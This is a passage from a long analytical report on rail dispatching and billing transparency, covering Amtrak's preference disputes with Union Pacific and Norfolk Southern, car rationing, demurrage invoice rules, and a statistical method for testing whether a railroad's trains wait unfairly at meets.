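Four large freight railroads rejected that reading in December 2024. As Trains reported, Canadian National argued that preference means giving "greater weight" to avoiding Amtrak delays than to avoiding freight delays, as far as practicable. CPKC described a corridor-wide strategy in which the top-priority train sometimes waits because that gets it to the next station sooner. BNSF warned that absolute preference would be disastrous for traffic flow. Union Pacific added that Amtrak must pay the extra costs it causes its host railroads, and that absolute preference could raise those costs enough to threaten the service.

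In 2015, the STB had proposed judging a host railroad's treatment of Amtrak as a whole, which was close to the railroads' position. It withdrew the proposal a year later, preferring to work out its approach case by case.

Each reading would require something different of a movement planner:

| Reading | What the planner would need | Would a tie with premium freight be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Amtrak | A rule against holding its trains for freight, except in an emergency | No |
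| Canadian National | A higher weight for Amtrak than for any freight train | No, if the number is a weight |
| CPKC | Top priority for Amtrak over the corridor, with some waits allowed | Probably not |
| STB's withdrawn 2015 proposal | No particular setting, as the test is the host's overall treatment | Possibly |

Union Pacific's tie therefore seems not to meet even the definition that another freight railroad offered when opposing Amtrak. CPKC also told the board that Amtrak trains "of course have priority even relative to expedited intermodal freights". Union Pacific could best answer that its dispatchers correct the planner when the two kinds of train conflict, but it would need override records to show that.

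The law's wording gives Amtrak a good argument. Congress made an exception for emergencies and let a railroad ask the STB for relief if preference would materially lessen the quality of freight service. No host railroad has ever asked for this relief, according to the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2024) in a later case. If railroads could already set preference aside whenever it was inefficient, they would have little need for that procedure.

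Early statements by Amtrak's own presidents support the railroads' position. In 1973, the year Congress created the right to preference, Amtrak's president told Congress that always giving preference to the passenger train was "not a real-world approach". His successor, who had worked in railroad operations, said in 1976 that putting a short passenger train into a siding could sometimes make it faster, particularly when the freight train would not fit.

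That last point suggests that a planner could first find the plans with the least total delay to the Amtrak train over its trip, and only then compare freight delays. The passenger train would still take a siding when that helped it, but never merely to save time for freight. This rule would not satisfy a literal reading of Amtrak's position and could still delay freight severely, but it would give an auditor something definite to test.

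### A settlement without a ruling

Union Pacific admitted that its service had been "unacceptably poor" but denied violating preference. It said that too few crews were available as traffic recovered from the pandemic, so freight trains ran far behind schedule and met the Sunset Limited in places where they normally would not. It also told the board that dispatchers' priorities had changed as they tried to keep freight crews from running out of hours. That statement comes close to conceding that a freight problem sometimes affected which train waited, but it does not show that Amtrak's train had to wait at any particular meet.

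Service then improved. According to Stephens (2024), in *UP says Sunset Limited timekeeping has improved*, Union Pacific reported that delays from freight interference fell by 40 percent in the year to September 2024. The railroad argued that its long trains and operating methods had not caused the delays, since it was still using them. Mathews (2025), in *Merging UP Settles Late-Trains Case With Amtrak*, concluded instead that the delays had been a choice and that Union Pacific could have prevented them.

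The improvement fits either explanation. More crews would have reduced the number of conflicts, while dispatchers who knew that regulators were watching might have resolved more of them in Amtrak's favour. To separate the two, an investigator would have to compare similar meets before and after and count how often the Amtrak train took the siding. The record may contain the evidence, but no ruling examined it.

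In January 2025, the Surface Transportation Board's *Statement from the Chairman Regarding the Sunset Limited Investigation* (2025) announced that the board was on track for a final decision by early summer. On July 31, before any decision on the first stage, Amtrak (2025) told the board that it had settled with Union Pacific. Union Pacific had made commitments about punctuality and accepted consequences for missing them, but the companies published neither the commitments nor the consequences. Union Pacific also agreed to continuous training for staff who deal with Amtrak and to a process for agreeing on a timetable. Neither Amtrak's notice to the board nor the companies' joint statement, published by Amtrak (2025), mentions the movement planner.

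On August 6, the board dismissed the complaint "with prejudice", so Amtrak cannot bring it again. The Surface Transportation Board's *STB Grants Amtrak Request to Dismiss Sunset Limited On-Time Performance Proceeding* (2025) quotes the chairman, Fuchs, praising the settlement and the staff's work on the evidence. The settlement came two days after Union Pacific announced its plan to merge with Norfolk Southern, a merger that needs the board's approval. A contributing editor quoted in Railway Age's *Amtrak, Union Pacific Settle Sunset Limited Dispute* (2025) found the timing suspicious, though it doesn't prove a motive.

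The investigation met only half of Bovens's test. Union Pacific had to explain itself to the board, which could question the explanations but never judged them. Any consequences are now a private matter between the companies. The meaning of preference and the status of the tied ranking remain undecided.

### The Crescent

The Justice Department took a different approach with Norfolk Southern, suing the railroad in federal court in July 2024 over the Crescent, a daily train between New York and New Orleans. Norfolk Southern controls 1,140 of the route's 1,377 miles. The only earlier suit of this kind, in 1979, also concerned the Sunset Limited and ended in an agreed court order, so it did not define preference either.

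The department could show the problem without any software records. In the year to September 2023, only 24 percent of southbound Crescent trains and 48 percent of northbound ones arrived within 15 minutes of schedule. Freight trains delayed the Crescent by a total of 60,173 minutes on Norfolk Southern's track that year. Union Pacific had blamed the timetable, but Norfolk Southern could not easily do the same because it had agreed to the current one in 2021, when it and Amtrak added 90 minutes to the schedule.

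The Justice Department backed this up with twelve dated examples. On February 17, 2024, the northbound Crescent lost two hours in Mississippi and Alabama after going into sidings three times for four freight trains. On June 22, 2023, it followed a freight train for 109 miles and lost two hours and 22 minutes because no siding could hold the freight train. The southbound Crescent waited 48 minutes for the same freight train that day.

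An outside party can reconstruct individual decisions like these from dates, train numbers and minutes of delay, but the examples don't show how often Norfolk Southern let the Crescent go first. The department also offered no count to support its statement that the "vast majority" of freight interference was unlawful. Norfolk Southern asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2025, arguing that the government's reading would cause gridlock.

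The two sides settled that September, with no finding of liability. The Justice Department's *Norfolk Southern Agrees to Give Amtrak Trains Highest Priority Over Freight Trains* (2025) lists the main terms. Norfolk Southern must:

- give all Amtrak trains the highest priority and train its employees to do so
- get a supervisor's approval for any dispatching decision that does not give an Amtrak train priority, except in an emergency
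- give the department records of delays to the Crescent on its track, and help to find their root causes
- have its vice president of compliance certify each year that it is complying with the agreement and the law

This is far more than Union Pacific and Amtrak disclosed, and it gives a public agency continuing access to evidence. Mathews (2025), in *I Was Wrong. And I Could Not Be Happier*, argues that Amtrak, both freight railroads and the department now agree on a concept of preference. That is hard to accept when Union Pacific's terms are secret. Even "highest priority" may not put Amtrak ahead of all freight, since Union Pacific gave Amtrak the highest number and then gave premium freight the same number. In its headline, the department promises priority "over freight trains", which should rule out a tie if the planner's settings reflect it.

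### Would supervisor approval work if software proposed the order?

Requiring supervisor approval suits a dispatcher who is choosing between two trains. The dispatcher has to stop, call a supervisor and justify holding the Amtrak train. That inconvenience probably discourages some bad decisions before anyone asks for approval.

The rule would not have prevented all the delays in the complaint. In six of the twelve examples, a dispatcher put the Crescent into a siding or behind a slower train, so the rule would plainly apply. In the others, the main trouble was a freight train that was too long for any siding, had no crew or was standing in the way. By the time the Crescent reached it, a supervisor would have had little left to approve, because the decisions that mattered came earlier, when managers planned the freight train's length, crew or stops.

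Neither the complaint nor the settlement announcement mentions planning software. But suppose Norfolk Southern's dispatchers used a planner like Union Pacific's, and it proposed holding the Crescent for 20 minutes. If the dispatcher has to accept the plan, accepting it is a dispatching decision and needs approval. If the planner sets the route automatically, nobody might ask for approval. The railroad could argue that no one had made a decision, but the argument would be weak because the company had promised to give Amtrak the highest priority.

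Having to call the supervisor would also no longer be a deterrent. A dispatcher who dislikes making the call may let the Amtrak train go first, but a planner with the wrong weights will keep proposing to hold it for freight. The supervisor might get dozens of requests in a shift, each with a calculation that appears to justify it, and start approving them without much thought.

Supervisor approval could still work if the railroad built it into the software. Before setting a route that made an Amtrak train wait for freight, the system would calculate the best plan with the Amtrak train going first and show the supervisor the delays under both plans. The supervisor would have to give a reason for choosing the freight train. If nobody answered in time, the Amtrak train would go first, so a slow reply would delay the railroad's own freight.

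Such a system might be stricter than one that relies on people. A busy dispatcher can fail to notice that a routine choice will delay an Amtrak train 60 miles away, but software can check every plan for such delays. The check has to come just before the system sets the route, because the planner may revise its plan many times before then.

The Justice Department would also need the approval records. Under the published terms it gets records of delays, which would show that the Crescent waited but perhaps not that a supervisor approved the wait. If supervisors had approved 500 requests and refused none, the department would have good reason to look at the planner's weights. The vice president who signs the yearly certificate would have to look at them too. Mathews notes that false certifications to the government have sent defence contractors to prison.

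### Performance since the settlements

The improvements that the parties advertised came before the settlements. The Justice Department said the Crescent's delay minutes fell 53 percent from 2024 to 2025. But Amtrak's figures, reported in *Justice Department, Norfolk Southern settle lawsuit over Amtrak’s Crescent* (Stephens, 2025), show that only freight interference fell by that much. All delays related to Norfolk Southern fell 34 percent, so the department probably applied the larger figure to the wrong category.

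Freight interference also fell by 42 percent across all the Amtrak routes that Norfolk Southern hosts. The lawsuit may have changed how the railroad behaved everywhere, or the railroad's service may have been improving anyway. Supervisor approval cannot explain the fall, because the railroad agreed to that approval only afterwards.

The national average for early 2026 was still well short of the federal standard, but it covers every long-distance train and host railroad, so it cannot show whether either settlement worked. A comparison should start with the punctuality figures for each train, which are also in the FRA's quarterly reports.

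That comparison needs care for the Sunset Limited. A longer timetable could raise punctuality without any change in dispatching, and the settlement includes a process for agreeing a new one. Longer timetables have not always helped, as Amtrak had already added 5 hours 45 minutes to the westbound schedule since 1996. Railway Age reported that the train also moved onto a five-mile stretch of Union Pacific track near Avondale, Louisiana, in April 2026. With only about 39 trips a quarter in each direction, three badly delayed trips could lower the result by nearly eight percentage points.

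Minutes of freight interference per trip would measure dispatching better than punctuality does, because a new timetable does not directly change them. But even a large drop in those minutes would not show outsiders whether Union Pacific had kept its promises, since they do not know what targets it accepted.

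## Car supply, container handling and the charges that follow

Amtrak had a timetable, its conductors' notes and a federal investigation, but still got no ruling on how Union Pacific ranked its trains. A grain elevator waiting for empty cars has only its order and a count of the cars that arrived. Customers have more information when a railroad or terminal bills them for storage, because regulators specify what many of those bills must contain.

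### How railroads ration empty cars

American railroads distribute grain cars in several ways, often at the same time. A customer with a standing order gets a set number of cars each week or month. In an auction, customers bid for a promise of cars in a particular period, and the winner pays the bid on top of the freight rate. Burlington Northern, a predecessor of BNSF, began selling such promises in 1988, and buyers can resell them. In a guaranteed-supply programme, a customer commits to using a whole train for months and gets it back after each trip. The railroad fills other orders by date, by lottery or at its own discretion.

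| Method | Who gets the cars | What an outsider can check | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order | Customers with a regular allotment | The allotment, if a tariff sets it | How the railroad cuts allotments in a shortage |
| Auction | The highest bidders | The auction terms and the winning bids | How many cars the railroad kept for ordinary orders |
| Guaranteed supply | Customers who commit for months | The programme's terms, if the railroad publishes them | Any private contract |
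| Date order or lottery | The oldest order, or the winner of the draw | The tariff | Other customers' orders |
| Discretion | Whoever the car distribution office chooses | Nothing | Nearly everything |

A public rule is of limited use without the numbers that go into it. Suppose elevator X gets 80 of the 180 cars in the earlier example on a standing order, and Y gets 60 that it bought at auction. The tariff assigns the other 40 to the oldest ordinary order, Z's September 1 order for 100 cars. If Z gets only 10, the railroad has broken its rule, but Z can't tell unless it knows that 40 were left. A railroad could also follow every published rule and still leave ordinary customers short by selling most of its fleet in advance.

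Railroads can also ration track space by refusing cars that customers own or lease. An embargo is a temporary notice that a railroad will not accept certain traffic. At the Surface Transportation Board's *Hearing on Oversight Pertaining to Union Pacific Railroad Company's Embargoes* (2022), Michael Seyfert of the National Grain and Feed Association testified that Union Pacific had issued more than 1,000 embargoes that year, up from 250 in 2020. Nearly all of them cited congestion.

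According to Seyfert, Union Pacific would tell customers they had too many cars in an area, and impose an embargo if they could not produce a plan the railroad accepted. Customers who gave in never appeared on the list of embargoes. Members also complained that Union Pacific did not share the data or logic behind its decisions, and worried that it sometimes relied on skewed data without knowing it. Some had refuted embargo declarations on the grounds that the data was skewed.

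Seyfert was speaking for shippers, and Union Pacific disputed who had caused the congestion. But a customer can at least challenge an embargo. Thomas Wilcox, the association's lawyer, explained that an embargo excuses a railroad from its duty to provide service only while something outside the railroad's control prevents that service. In the few congestion cases he had found, someone other than the railroad that declared the embargo had caused the congestion.

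Shippers have less to challenge when a railroad doesn't fill a car order. Union Pacific reported to the STB that, on December 7, 2022, customers were still waiting for 1,088 grain cars they had ordered at least 11 days earlier, up from 471 a year before. These totals do not show which customers were waiting.

### India's order of priority

India publishes its ranking of rail freight. Under section 71 of the Railways Act 1989, the central government can direct the railways to give some goods preference, and the Ministry of Railways uses this power to issue a Preferential Traffic Order. In its long-standing form, the order puts approved military traffic first, followed by disaster relief and food grain for public distribution, then traffic the railways programmed in advance, and finally everything else. Within a class, the earliest registered request generally comes first.

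If an Indian cement maker's wagons went to a later request in the same class, it can point to a public rule. It has no such argument if the wagons went to grain for public distribution, however long it waited. Officials can also restrict loading for congested destinations, so a wagon given out of turn doesn't prove a breach. An order under section 71 lapses after a year unless the government renews it, and the classes have changed over time, so a customer needs the version of the order in force on the day of the allotment.

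The Indian government owns the railway and is politically accountable for the ranking. A private American railroad would resist publishing its ranking, because it partly reflects what customers pay. But the railroad could publish the sequence in which it fills ordinary orders without revealing any customer's price.

### From the stack to the storage bill

At a container terminal, a program called a terminal operating system assigns each arriving container a place in the stacks, sends crane operators their next lifts and offers appointments to truck drivers. If containers are leaving by train, the program can use the departure time to put those needed first near the top. The collection time for a container leaving by truck may not be known until a driver books an appointment, so its place in the stack depends on a forecast.

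An appointment lets the terminal dig out a buried container before the driver arrives. Terminals limit the number of appointments per hour to match their cranes and staff, and this limit can determine who pays for storage. Suppose a train delivers a container on Monday and the customer has until Wednesday to collect it free. The customer tries to book on Monday, but the terminal has assigned the crane to an outbound train, so the first available appointment is on Thursday. The customer is then billed for Thursday's storage.

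Serving the train first may have been sensible, and the program may have worked as designed. The customer still pays for a delay it could not prevent, and the terminal, which set the limit, may collect the money. The crane log would show an ordinary lift on Thursday, but not the customer's failed attempt to book on Monday unless the system saves unsuccessful searches. A driver or cargo owner who cannot get an appointment should therefore save a dated screenshot. An auditor should ask how many appointments the terminal offered, who set the limit and whether any customers had reserved places.

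### What a railroad must put on a demurrage invoice

For railcars, the STB's rules force the railroad to disclose part of the history behind a charge. The Surface Transportation Board's *Demurrage Liability* (2023) requires Class I railroads to identify each car on the invoice and give its waybill date, origin, contents and the parties to the shipment. The railroad must also give the dates and times when:

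- it originally estimated that the car would arrive
- it received the car from another railroad, if there was one
- it placed the car on the customer's track, or "constructively" placed it
- it notified the customer of a constructive placement
- the customer ordered the car in, if it was waiting in a yard
- the customer released the car

Constructive placement means the railroad has the car ready but can't deliver it for a reason it attributes to the customer, such as a full track. The time limit can start while the car is still in the railroad's yard. The invoice must also show credits and debits, and the railroad must provide all this information in a form a computer can process.

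The large railroads opposed the rules, arguing that shippers would use minor errors to challenge valid bills and that federal regulators had repealed record-keeping rules for demurrage in 1982. The board replied in the Federal Register's *Demurrage Billing Requirements* (2021) that railroads already used this information in the ordinary course of business. Customers had told the board that they struggled to find wrong charges even after much work.

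The original arrival estimate was the most contested item, and probably the most useful for anyone investigating a dispatching decision. Railroads update their estimates as a car moves, so the latest estimate may look accurate by the time the car arrives. Comparing the actual arrival with the first estimate shows how far the trip departed from the plan. BNSF objected that a car can miss its estimate for innumerable reasons, including the customer's conduct, and Canadian National warned that railroads might start adding a "sizeable cushion" to their estimates. The board accepted that a missed estimate does not prove fault, but kept the requirement because the original estimate helps customers decide which charges to investigate.

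The board did not require demurrage bills to give the reasons for a charge, although a group of coal shippers and an electricity cooperative had asked for them. Those two had also asked for where and when a railroad parked a train along the way, and grain shippers wanted the date of the original car order and any missed deliveries or collections. The board decided that these details mattered less for a first check of the bill and that a customer could demand them in a formal case. A bill can therefore show that a car arrived three days late without showing that it spent two of those days behind a higher-priority train.

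The board will count information missing from an invoice as evidence in deciding whether the charge was reasonable, but an incomplete invoice is not automatically invalid. A railroad doesn't have to supply information that a connecting railroad never gave it, though it should note the gap on the invoice.

### Charges for delays the railroad caused

In its *Policy Statement on Demurrage and Accessorial Rules and Charges* (2020), the STB said railroads generally should not charge for delays outside a customer's reasonable control. Its examples included missed collections that the railroad had scheduled and bunching, in which a railroad delivers far more cars at once than the customer ordered.

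The Association of American Railroads argued that demurrage also compensates a railroad for the use of its cars and track, and that liability had never depended on the customer being at fault. The board acknowledged the compensation but considered the incentive to unload faster more important, and that incentive has no effect when the customer could not have avoided the delay.

That reasoning is strong when the railroad sending the bill caused the bunching. It is harder to apply when a connecting railroad caused it, because cars the delivering railroad did not delay fill its yard too. Canadian Pacific cited a 1939 decision that customers owe demurrage unless the delivering railroad is at fault. The board still wants railroads to consider delays on other lines and encourages them to recover the cost from one another. This seems fairer than charging the customer, who usually knows least about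 what happened between the two railroads.

The policy statement is not binding, so a customer would still have to show that the particular charge was unreasonable under the statute. The board also declined to set a minimum free time, although some railroads had cut it from 48 hours to 24, and at least one had removed it for some private cars. Less free time makes dispatching and yard decisions more expensive for customers, because even a small cluster of late cars can produce a bill.

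### A disputed bill

Suppose a plant has track space for five railcars and unloads five a day, seven days a week. Its supplier ships 20 cars, and the railroad originally estimates that five will arrive each day from March 2 to March 5. All 20 reach the railroad's yard on March 5. The tariff allows one free day, March 6, and then charges $150 a day for each car, up to and including the day the plant orders it in. The plant takes five cars a day from March 6 to March 9.

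| Day the plant takes the cars | Cars | Chargeable days per car | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 5 | 0 | $0 |
| March 7 | 5 | 1 | $750 |
| March 8 | 5 | 2 | $1,500 |
| March 9 | 5 | 3 | $2,250 |
| Total | 20 | | $4,500 |

If the cars had arrived as first estimated, the plant would have taken each group on its free day and owed nothing. To dispute the bill, the plant has to work out which entries it can confirm.

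| Entry on the invoice | Source | What the plant can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Waybill dates | Shipping papers | The supplier's records |
| Original estimates, March 2 to 5 | The railroad's system | Estimates it saved at the time, if any |
| Receipt from another railroad | The railroad's system | The other railroad's records, if it will share them |
| Constructive placement, March 5 | The railroad's system | The notice it received, or a sensor on the car |
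| Cars ordered in, March 6 to 9 | The railroad's system | Its own orders |
| Delivery to the plant and release | The railroad's system | Its gate log and release messages |
| Credits | The railroad's system | The tariff and earlier invoices |

The plant can use its records to show that it kept unloading at its normal pace, and the supplier's records to show that the supplier shipped five cars a day and so did not cause the bunching by sending them together. That leaves the railroad, or a connecting railroad, to explain why cars shipped on four different days arrived on the same day.

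Even then, the railroad might have a partial answer. Suppose the plant's pump failed on March 8, so the plant took the last ten cars a day late and added $1,500 to the bill. The railroad could argue that the plant owes at least that much. The plant could reply that it would have taken all 20 cars by March 6 if they had arrived on time, so the pump failure would not have mattered. I think the plant has the better argument, but the invoice doesn't contain enough information to settle the dispute.

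The invoice also does not show where the first 15 cars waited. A movement planner might have held their trains at meets, or a manager might have kept the cars back to fill a longer train. The plant can probably get the charge cancelled without knowing this, but to prevent a repeat next month, it has to ask for the railroad's movement records.

A warehouse that unloads cars for other companies can owe demurrage on freight it doesn't own if the railroad gave it notice of the tariff beforehand. A Class I railroad must bill the shipper instead if the warehouse and the shipper agree that the shipper will pay and jointly notify the railroad.

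### The stricter rule for ocean containers

The Federal Maritime Commission (FMC) regulates ocean carriers and marine terminals in US trade. Its billing rule, in the eCFR's *Demurrage and Detention* (2024), covers charges for terminal space and container use, and puts more pressure on the company sending the bill than the STB's rule does.

| Question | STB rule for Class I railroads | FMC rule |
|---|---|---|
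| What happens if a required item is missing? | The charge may stand, but the omission counts as evidence | The customer does not have to pay |
| How soon must the bill arrive? | No fixed limit | The company must issue it within 30 days of the last charge |
| How long does the customer have to object? | A "reasonable" time | At least 30 days |
| Must the company state that it did not cause the delay? | No | Yes |
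| Who must prove that the charge is reasonable? | Usually the customer who complains | The ocean carrier, if the customer files a charge complaint |

The last difference comes from the Ocean Shipping Reform Act of 2022, which created a simpler complaint process and put the burden of proof on the ocean carrier. That burden matters a great deal when software controls the container, because a customer who had to prove a charge unreasonable would need the terminal's records. Under the Act, the carrier has to obtain them to prove the charge reasonable. The provision refers to charges by common carriers, so it may not cover a terminal operator that bills the customer directly.

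The rule requires the billing party to state that its own performance did not cause or contribute to the charge. This statement is less helpful than it looks, because an ocean carrier might truthfully sign it even though a separate terminal company had no appointments. The invoice for an import must include the date the container became available, but it does not have to include the first appointment a driver could have booked.

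The courts have since limited the commission in two cases. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside the commission's decision that the shipping line Evergreen could not charge a trucking company for days when the port was closed. The court found that the commission had not properly considered whether the charge might have encouraged the trucker to return the container earlier. A port closure is therefore good evidence against a charge, but does not automatically cancel it.

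On September 23, 2025, the same court struck down a section of the billing rule that limited who could receive an invoice. The Federal Maritime Commission (FMC) had based the limit on who had a contract with the billing company, but barred bills to truckers even when they had one. Husch Blackwell's *Appeals Court Decision Reshapes Detention and Demurrage Billing Landscape for Truckers* notes that truckers often have such contracts. A trucker may therefore be billed for a container it could not collect, although the invoice must still explain why the trucker is liable. The FMC's announcement of the ruling confirms that the court left the rest of the rule in place.

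### Containers that fall between the regulators

The FMC's rule covers bills from ocean carriers, marine terminal operators and companies that resell space on ships, but not bills from railroads. The STB's invoice rule covers railcars, and the board exempted most container traffic from regulation long ago. In 2020 the board clarified that some of its exemptions do not extend to demurrage, but the clarification dealt with boxcars and various commodities, not containers.

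An imported container might travel by rail from Los Angeles to a railroad's terminal near Chicago and wait there for a crane. If the ocean carrier bills the importer for keeping the container too long, the FMC's rule probably applies, because the charge concerns the use of a shipping container. If the railroad bills the importer for storage, neither invoice rule appears to apply. The importer would have to rely on its contract or persuade the STB to lift the exemption. A shipper whose container never goes to sea has the same problem.

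The bill for the same late lift must therefore include about 20 details or almost none, depending on which company sends it. An importer can reduce the risk by asking, before the container moves, who will bill for storage at the inland terminal and under what terms.

### Sensors as a shared record

RailPulse, a company formed in 2020 by railroads, car owners and shippers, collects location data from GPS devices on railcars. Customers can use the data to check some of the dates on a demurrage bill. RailPulse announced in *Solving the data dispute* (2026) that from October 1, 2026, these data would be the "definitive record" in disputes over demurrage and storage between its subscribers and member railroads, with limited exceptions. The members include CPKC, CSX, Norfolk Southern and Union Pacific. The announcement does not name BNSF or Canadian National.

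*RailPulse develops demurrage-dispute tool* (Stagl, 2026) reports that RailPulse is writing the terms for using railcar location data into its subscription agreement. That would give customers a contractual right to hold a railroad to a car's recorded location. Norfolk Southern's *RailPulse sets new GPS data standard for dispute resolution* explains that all the railroads and customers on a shipment's waybill can see the data, whoever owns the car.

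In the invented dispute, a sensor could confirm that the cars reached the yard on March 5 and show where they had stopped on the way, which would give the plant the locations that the STB left off the invoice. It could not confirm the original estimates, show why a train stopped, or show whether the plant's track was full, which constructive placement partly depends on.

Few customers can use the tool yet. Stagl reports that 41,000 cars have the devices, which is less than 3 percent of the roughly 1.6 million freight cars in North America. Railroads will also keep billing under their existing procedures, so a customer still has to notice a wrong charge and dispute it. A customer should read the exceptions before subscribing, since the announcements do not list them. It should also ask to see unprocessed data, because RailPulse logs more than 2.6 million events a day and cleans about 1.5 million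 of them. If the cleaning removes a short stop, a "definitive" record could be wrong.

### Could a railroad owe particulars when there is no bill?

Invoice rules work partly because the railroad wants to be paid. It has to identify a customer, a period and an amount, and it risks losing the money if it cannot support the charge. When a grain elevator gets no cars, the railroad sends it no document and has little reason to volunteer one.

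The STB could require a notice instead. When an order had gone unfilled for 11 days, which is already a cut-off in the board's service data, the railroad would have to send the customer a few facts. Z's notice might read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cars ordered, and date | 100 on September 1 |
| Cars supplied | 10 |
| Cars available in the area | 180 |
| Cars committed in advance | 140 |
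| Rule for the other 40 | Oldest order first |
| Date of the newest order that received any of them | September 4 |

Z could see from the last two lines that the railroad had filled a later order before Z's. It would not need the other customer's name, the planner's code or an expert. If the rule were "at the railroad's discretion", the railroad would at least have to admit that in the notice.

Railroads would object to the cost and the risk of litigation, as they did with invoices. The cost argument is weak, because a railroad can't distribute cars without knowing most of these numbers. Confidentiality is a better objection, because if an area has only three elevators, Z could easily work out who got the cars. The railroad might have to report totals for a larger region instead. Railroads might also discourage customers from placing orders that the railroads did not expect to fill, so the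 duty should cover refused requests as well as accepted orders.

The Surface Transportation Board already requires some service information unrelated to billing. Its *Updating Class I Rail Carrier Reporting Requirements* (2026) required large railroads to report two measures every week from July 8, 2026: how often shipments arrive close to the original estimate, and how often the railroad delivers and collects cars in the planned period. Each railroad must publish its method, and the board can order changes, audit the records and require corrected figures. But the figures are totals for a railroad or one of its divisions, so good service to most customers could hide constant delays for one. As proposed, the measures also leave out container traffic and trains that carry a single commodity, such as grain or coal, from one origin to one destination.

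A duty to send notices would be hard to enforce because the customer has no payment to withhold. The board could treat a missing notice as evidence that the allocation was unreasonable, much as it treats a missing item on an invoice. This would be weaker than the FMC's rule, but it would give railroads a legal incentive to send the notices.

Notices would suit embargoes, missed collections and refused truck appointments, since each affects an identifiable customer who can check the details against its own records. They would be less useful for train meets, because a large railroad has too many for anyone to read a notice about each one. The important entries in those notices would be priority weights and the scores of rejected plans, which a shipper could not check against its own records, so somebody would have to test the software.

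## Testing the decisions from outside and from inside

A shipper who suspects that a railroad's software favours other customers can start testing that suspicion without seeing the software, because its decisions affect where trains stop and for how long. With enough data on these stops, the shipper can tell whether its trains wait more often than others. Finding out why usually requires access to the railroad's systems.

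### What an outsider can measure

| Data | What they cover | Who can get them | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| STB weekly service data | Trains held, cars that have not moved for 48 hours, overdue grain car orders, on-time arrival | Anyone | Nothing about individual customers |
| Car location messages | When a car passed a trackside reader or changed status | The car's owner, shipper or receiver | Other customers' cars, and stops between readers |
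| Sensors on cars, such as RailPulse's | A car's position and movements | The parties to the shipment | Few cars have them |
| Delay reports | Minutes lost and the stated cause | Mostly passenger operators | Whether the dispatcher had a better option |

The Surface Transportation Board publishes more than a dozen weekly measures of rail service. The closest to a dispatching measure is the average number of trains held each day, by train type and cause. According to RSI Logistics' *Railroad Performance Metrics*, that figure counts only trains held for more than six hours. If so, it would not include a 40-minute wait at a meet, even if the same train waited every night.

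Railroads sometimes revise these figures or lose them. Union Pacific restated its held-train count for the first 14 weeks of 2024, and CSX could not recover its data for October 27–29, 2026, after a system outage. Anyone who relies on the figures should save a dated copy each week.

Averages can also leave the regulator puzzled. In *RailTrends Speech*, Oberman (2023), then the STB's chairman, cited Union Pacific's claims that it ran a 70-mile-an-hour railroad and that its cars travelled 210 miles a day. At that speed, he calculated, the cars needed only three hours to cover the distance. He said that after nearly five years on the board, he still could not understand what the trains were doing for the other 21 hours. The comparison was partly rhetorical, because the daily mileage includes time in yards. But he could not tell from the published figure how much of the day the cars spent in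 yards and how much in sidings.

Location messages are more useful because they concern particular cars. Union Pacific (2026) advertises that customers can track their freight and connect directly to its systems, so a customer could collect the messages automatically and build a history, but only for its own cars. To show that it waits more than other customers, it also needs data about them, and it may need that data before it can get anything from the railroad.

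Even BNSF, a large railroad with its own dispatchers, found this out in 2026. It runs trains over some of Union Pacific's lines under conditions that the STB attached to a merger in 1996, and the dispatching protocols require Union Pacific to treat those trains equally. Ordinary shippers can invoke nothing as close to a rule about which train waits when two meet. Trains' *BNSF asks STB to review UP’s compliance with UP-SP merger conditions* reports that BNSF accused Union Pacific of favouring its own traffic, partly by holding its trains on single-track main lines where they blocked BNSF's. Union Pacific replied that the petition had no evidence and was really an attempt to oppose its merger with Norfolk Southern.

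In *BNSF Railway Company—Petition for Review—UP/SP Merger Conditions* (2026), the Surface Transportation Board refused, for the time being, to let BNSF obtain evidence from Union Pacific first and specify remedies later. The board called BNSF's assertions "vague and incomplete" and noted that the only supporting document was a copy of the agreement between the two railroads. It required BNSF to list the incidents it wanted considered, name the terms it thought Union Pacific had violated, and supply whatever evidence it had. A shipper will probably need at least a dated list of waits, and a comparison with other trains would make the list far more persuasive.

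### A test of 1,000 meets

Suppose several shippers on a single-track line pool their data through a trade association. They put sensors on their cars and cameras near the sidings, and record whether each train waited or ran through when it met another. The association then compares 500 meets involving customer X's trains with a separate sample of 500 involving other members' trains.

X's trains waited at 300 of their meets, or 60 percent. The others waited at 240 of theirs, or 48 percent. The gap is 12 percentage points, and the usual formula for its margin of error is:

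margin = 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 500) = 0.061

The 95 percent interval therefore runs from about 6 to 18 points. If the railroad treated both groups alike and each meet were independent, a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Meets are not fully independent, however. A train that leaves late may miss its planned place at every siding, so one bad night can add ten waits to the count. If each trip includes ten meets and results within a trip have a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens to roughly 3.5 to 20.5 points. That interval still excludes zero, but with a correlation of 0.3 its lower end would be almost zero. The association should therefore count trips as well as meets, and collect data from many nights.

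The association should also decide what to test before looking at the results. If it ran the same comparison on 20 lines where the railroad treated everyone alike, it would expect to find one "significant" gap by chance. A railroad's lawyer could fairly ask how many comparisons it had made.

The next step is to look for an innocent explanation. Train length is an obvious candidate because a train longer than a siding cannot wait in it. Each shipper knows how many cars its trains had, so the association can sort the trains into short and long.

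| | X's trains that waited | Others' trains that waited |
|---|---|---|
| Short trains | 280 of 400 (70%) | 196 of 280 (70%) |
| Long trains | 20 of 100 (20%) | 44 of 220 (20%) |
| All trains | 300 of 500 (60%) | 240 of 500 (48%) |

X's short trains waited exactly as often as other short trains, and its long trains waited exactly as often as other long trains. X waited more overall because 80 percent of its meets involved a short train, compared with 56 percent for the others. That 24-point difference, multiplied by the 50-point difference in waiting rates between short and long trains, accounts for the entire 12-point gap.

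The railroad might now ask for the complaint to be dropped, but whether it should be depends on who decided the length of X's trains. If X orders short trains because its loading track is short, length is a fair explanation. If X offers enough freight for long trains and the railroad splits it into short ones, the railroad has put X in the group that waits. With the same mix of lengths as everyone else, X would have waited at about 240 of its meets instead of 300.

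Comparing trains of the same length tests only whether the dispatcher or planner treated X differently once the trains were on the line. It leaves out how the railroad built the trains. X may still have a complaint, but about how the railroad builds trains rather than the choice at the siding. The association would then need to know how the railroad decides train length, and whether it gives longer trains to other customers with similar volumes and loading tracks.

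A comparison by priority class would have the same flaw. If the railroad puts X in a low class, X's trains will look fairly treated next to others in that class. It is safer to control for facts the railroad does not choose, such as the weather or the season. The association should also include facts the railroad does choose, but report the gap both with and without them. It should also check which train reached the siding first, since the first arrival ordinarily goes in.

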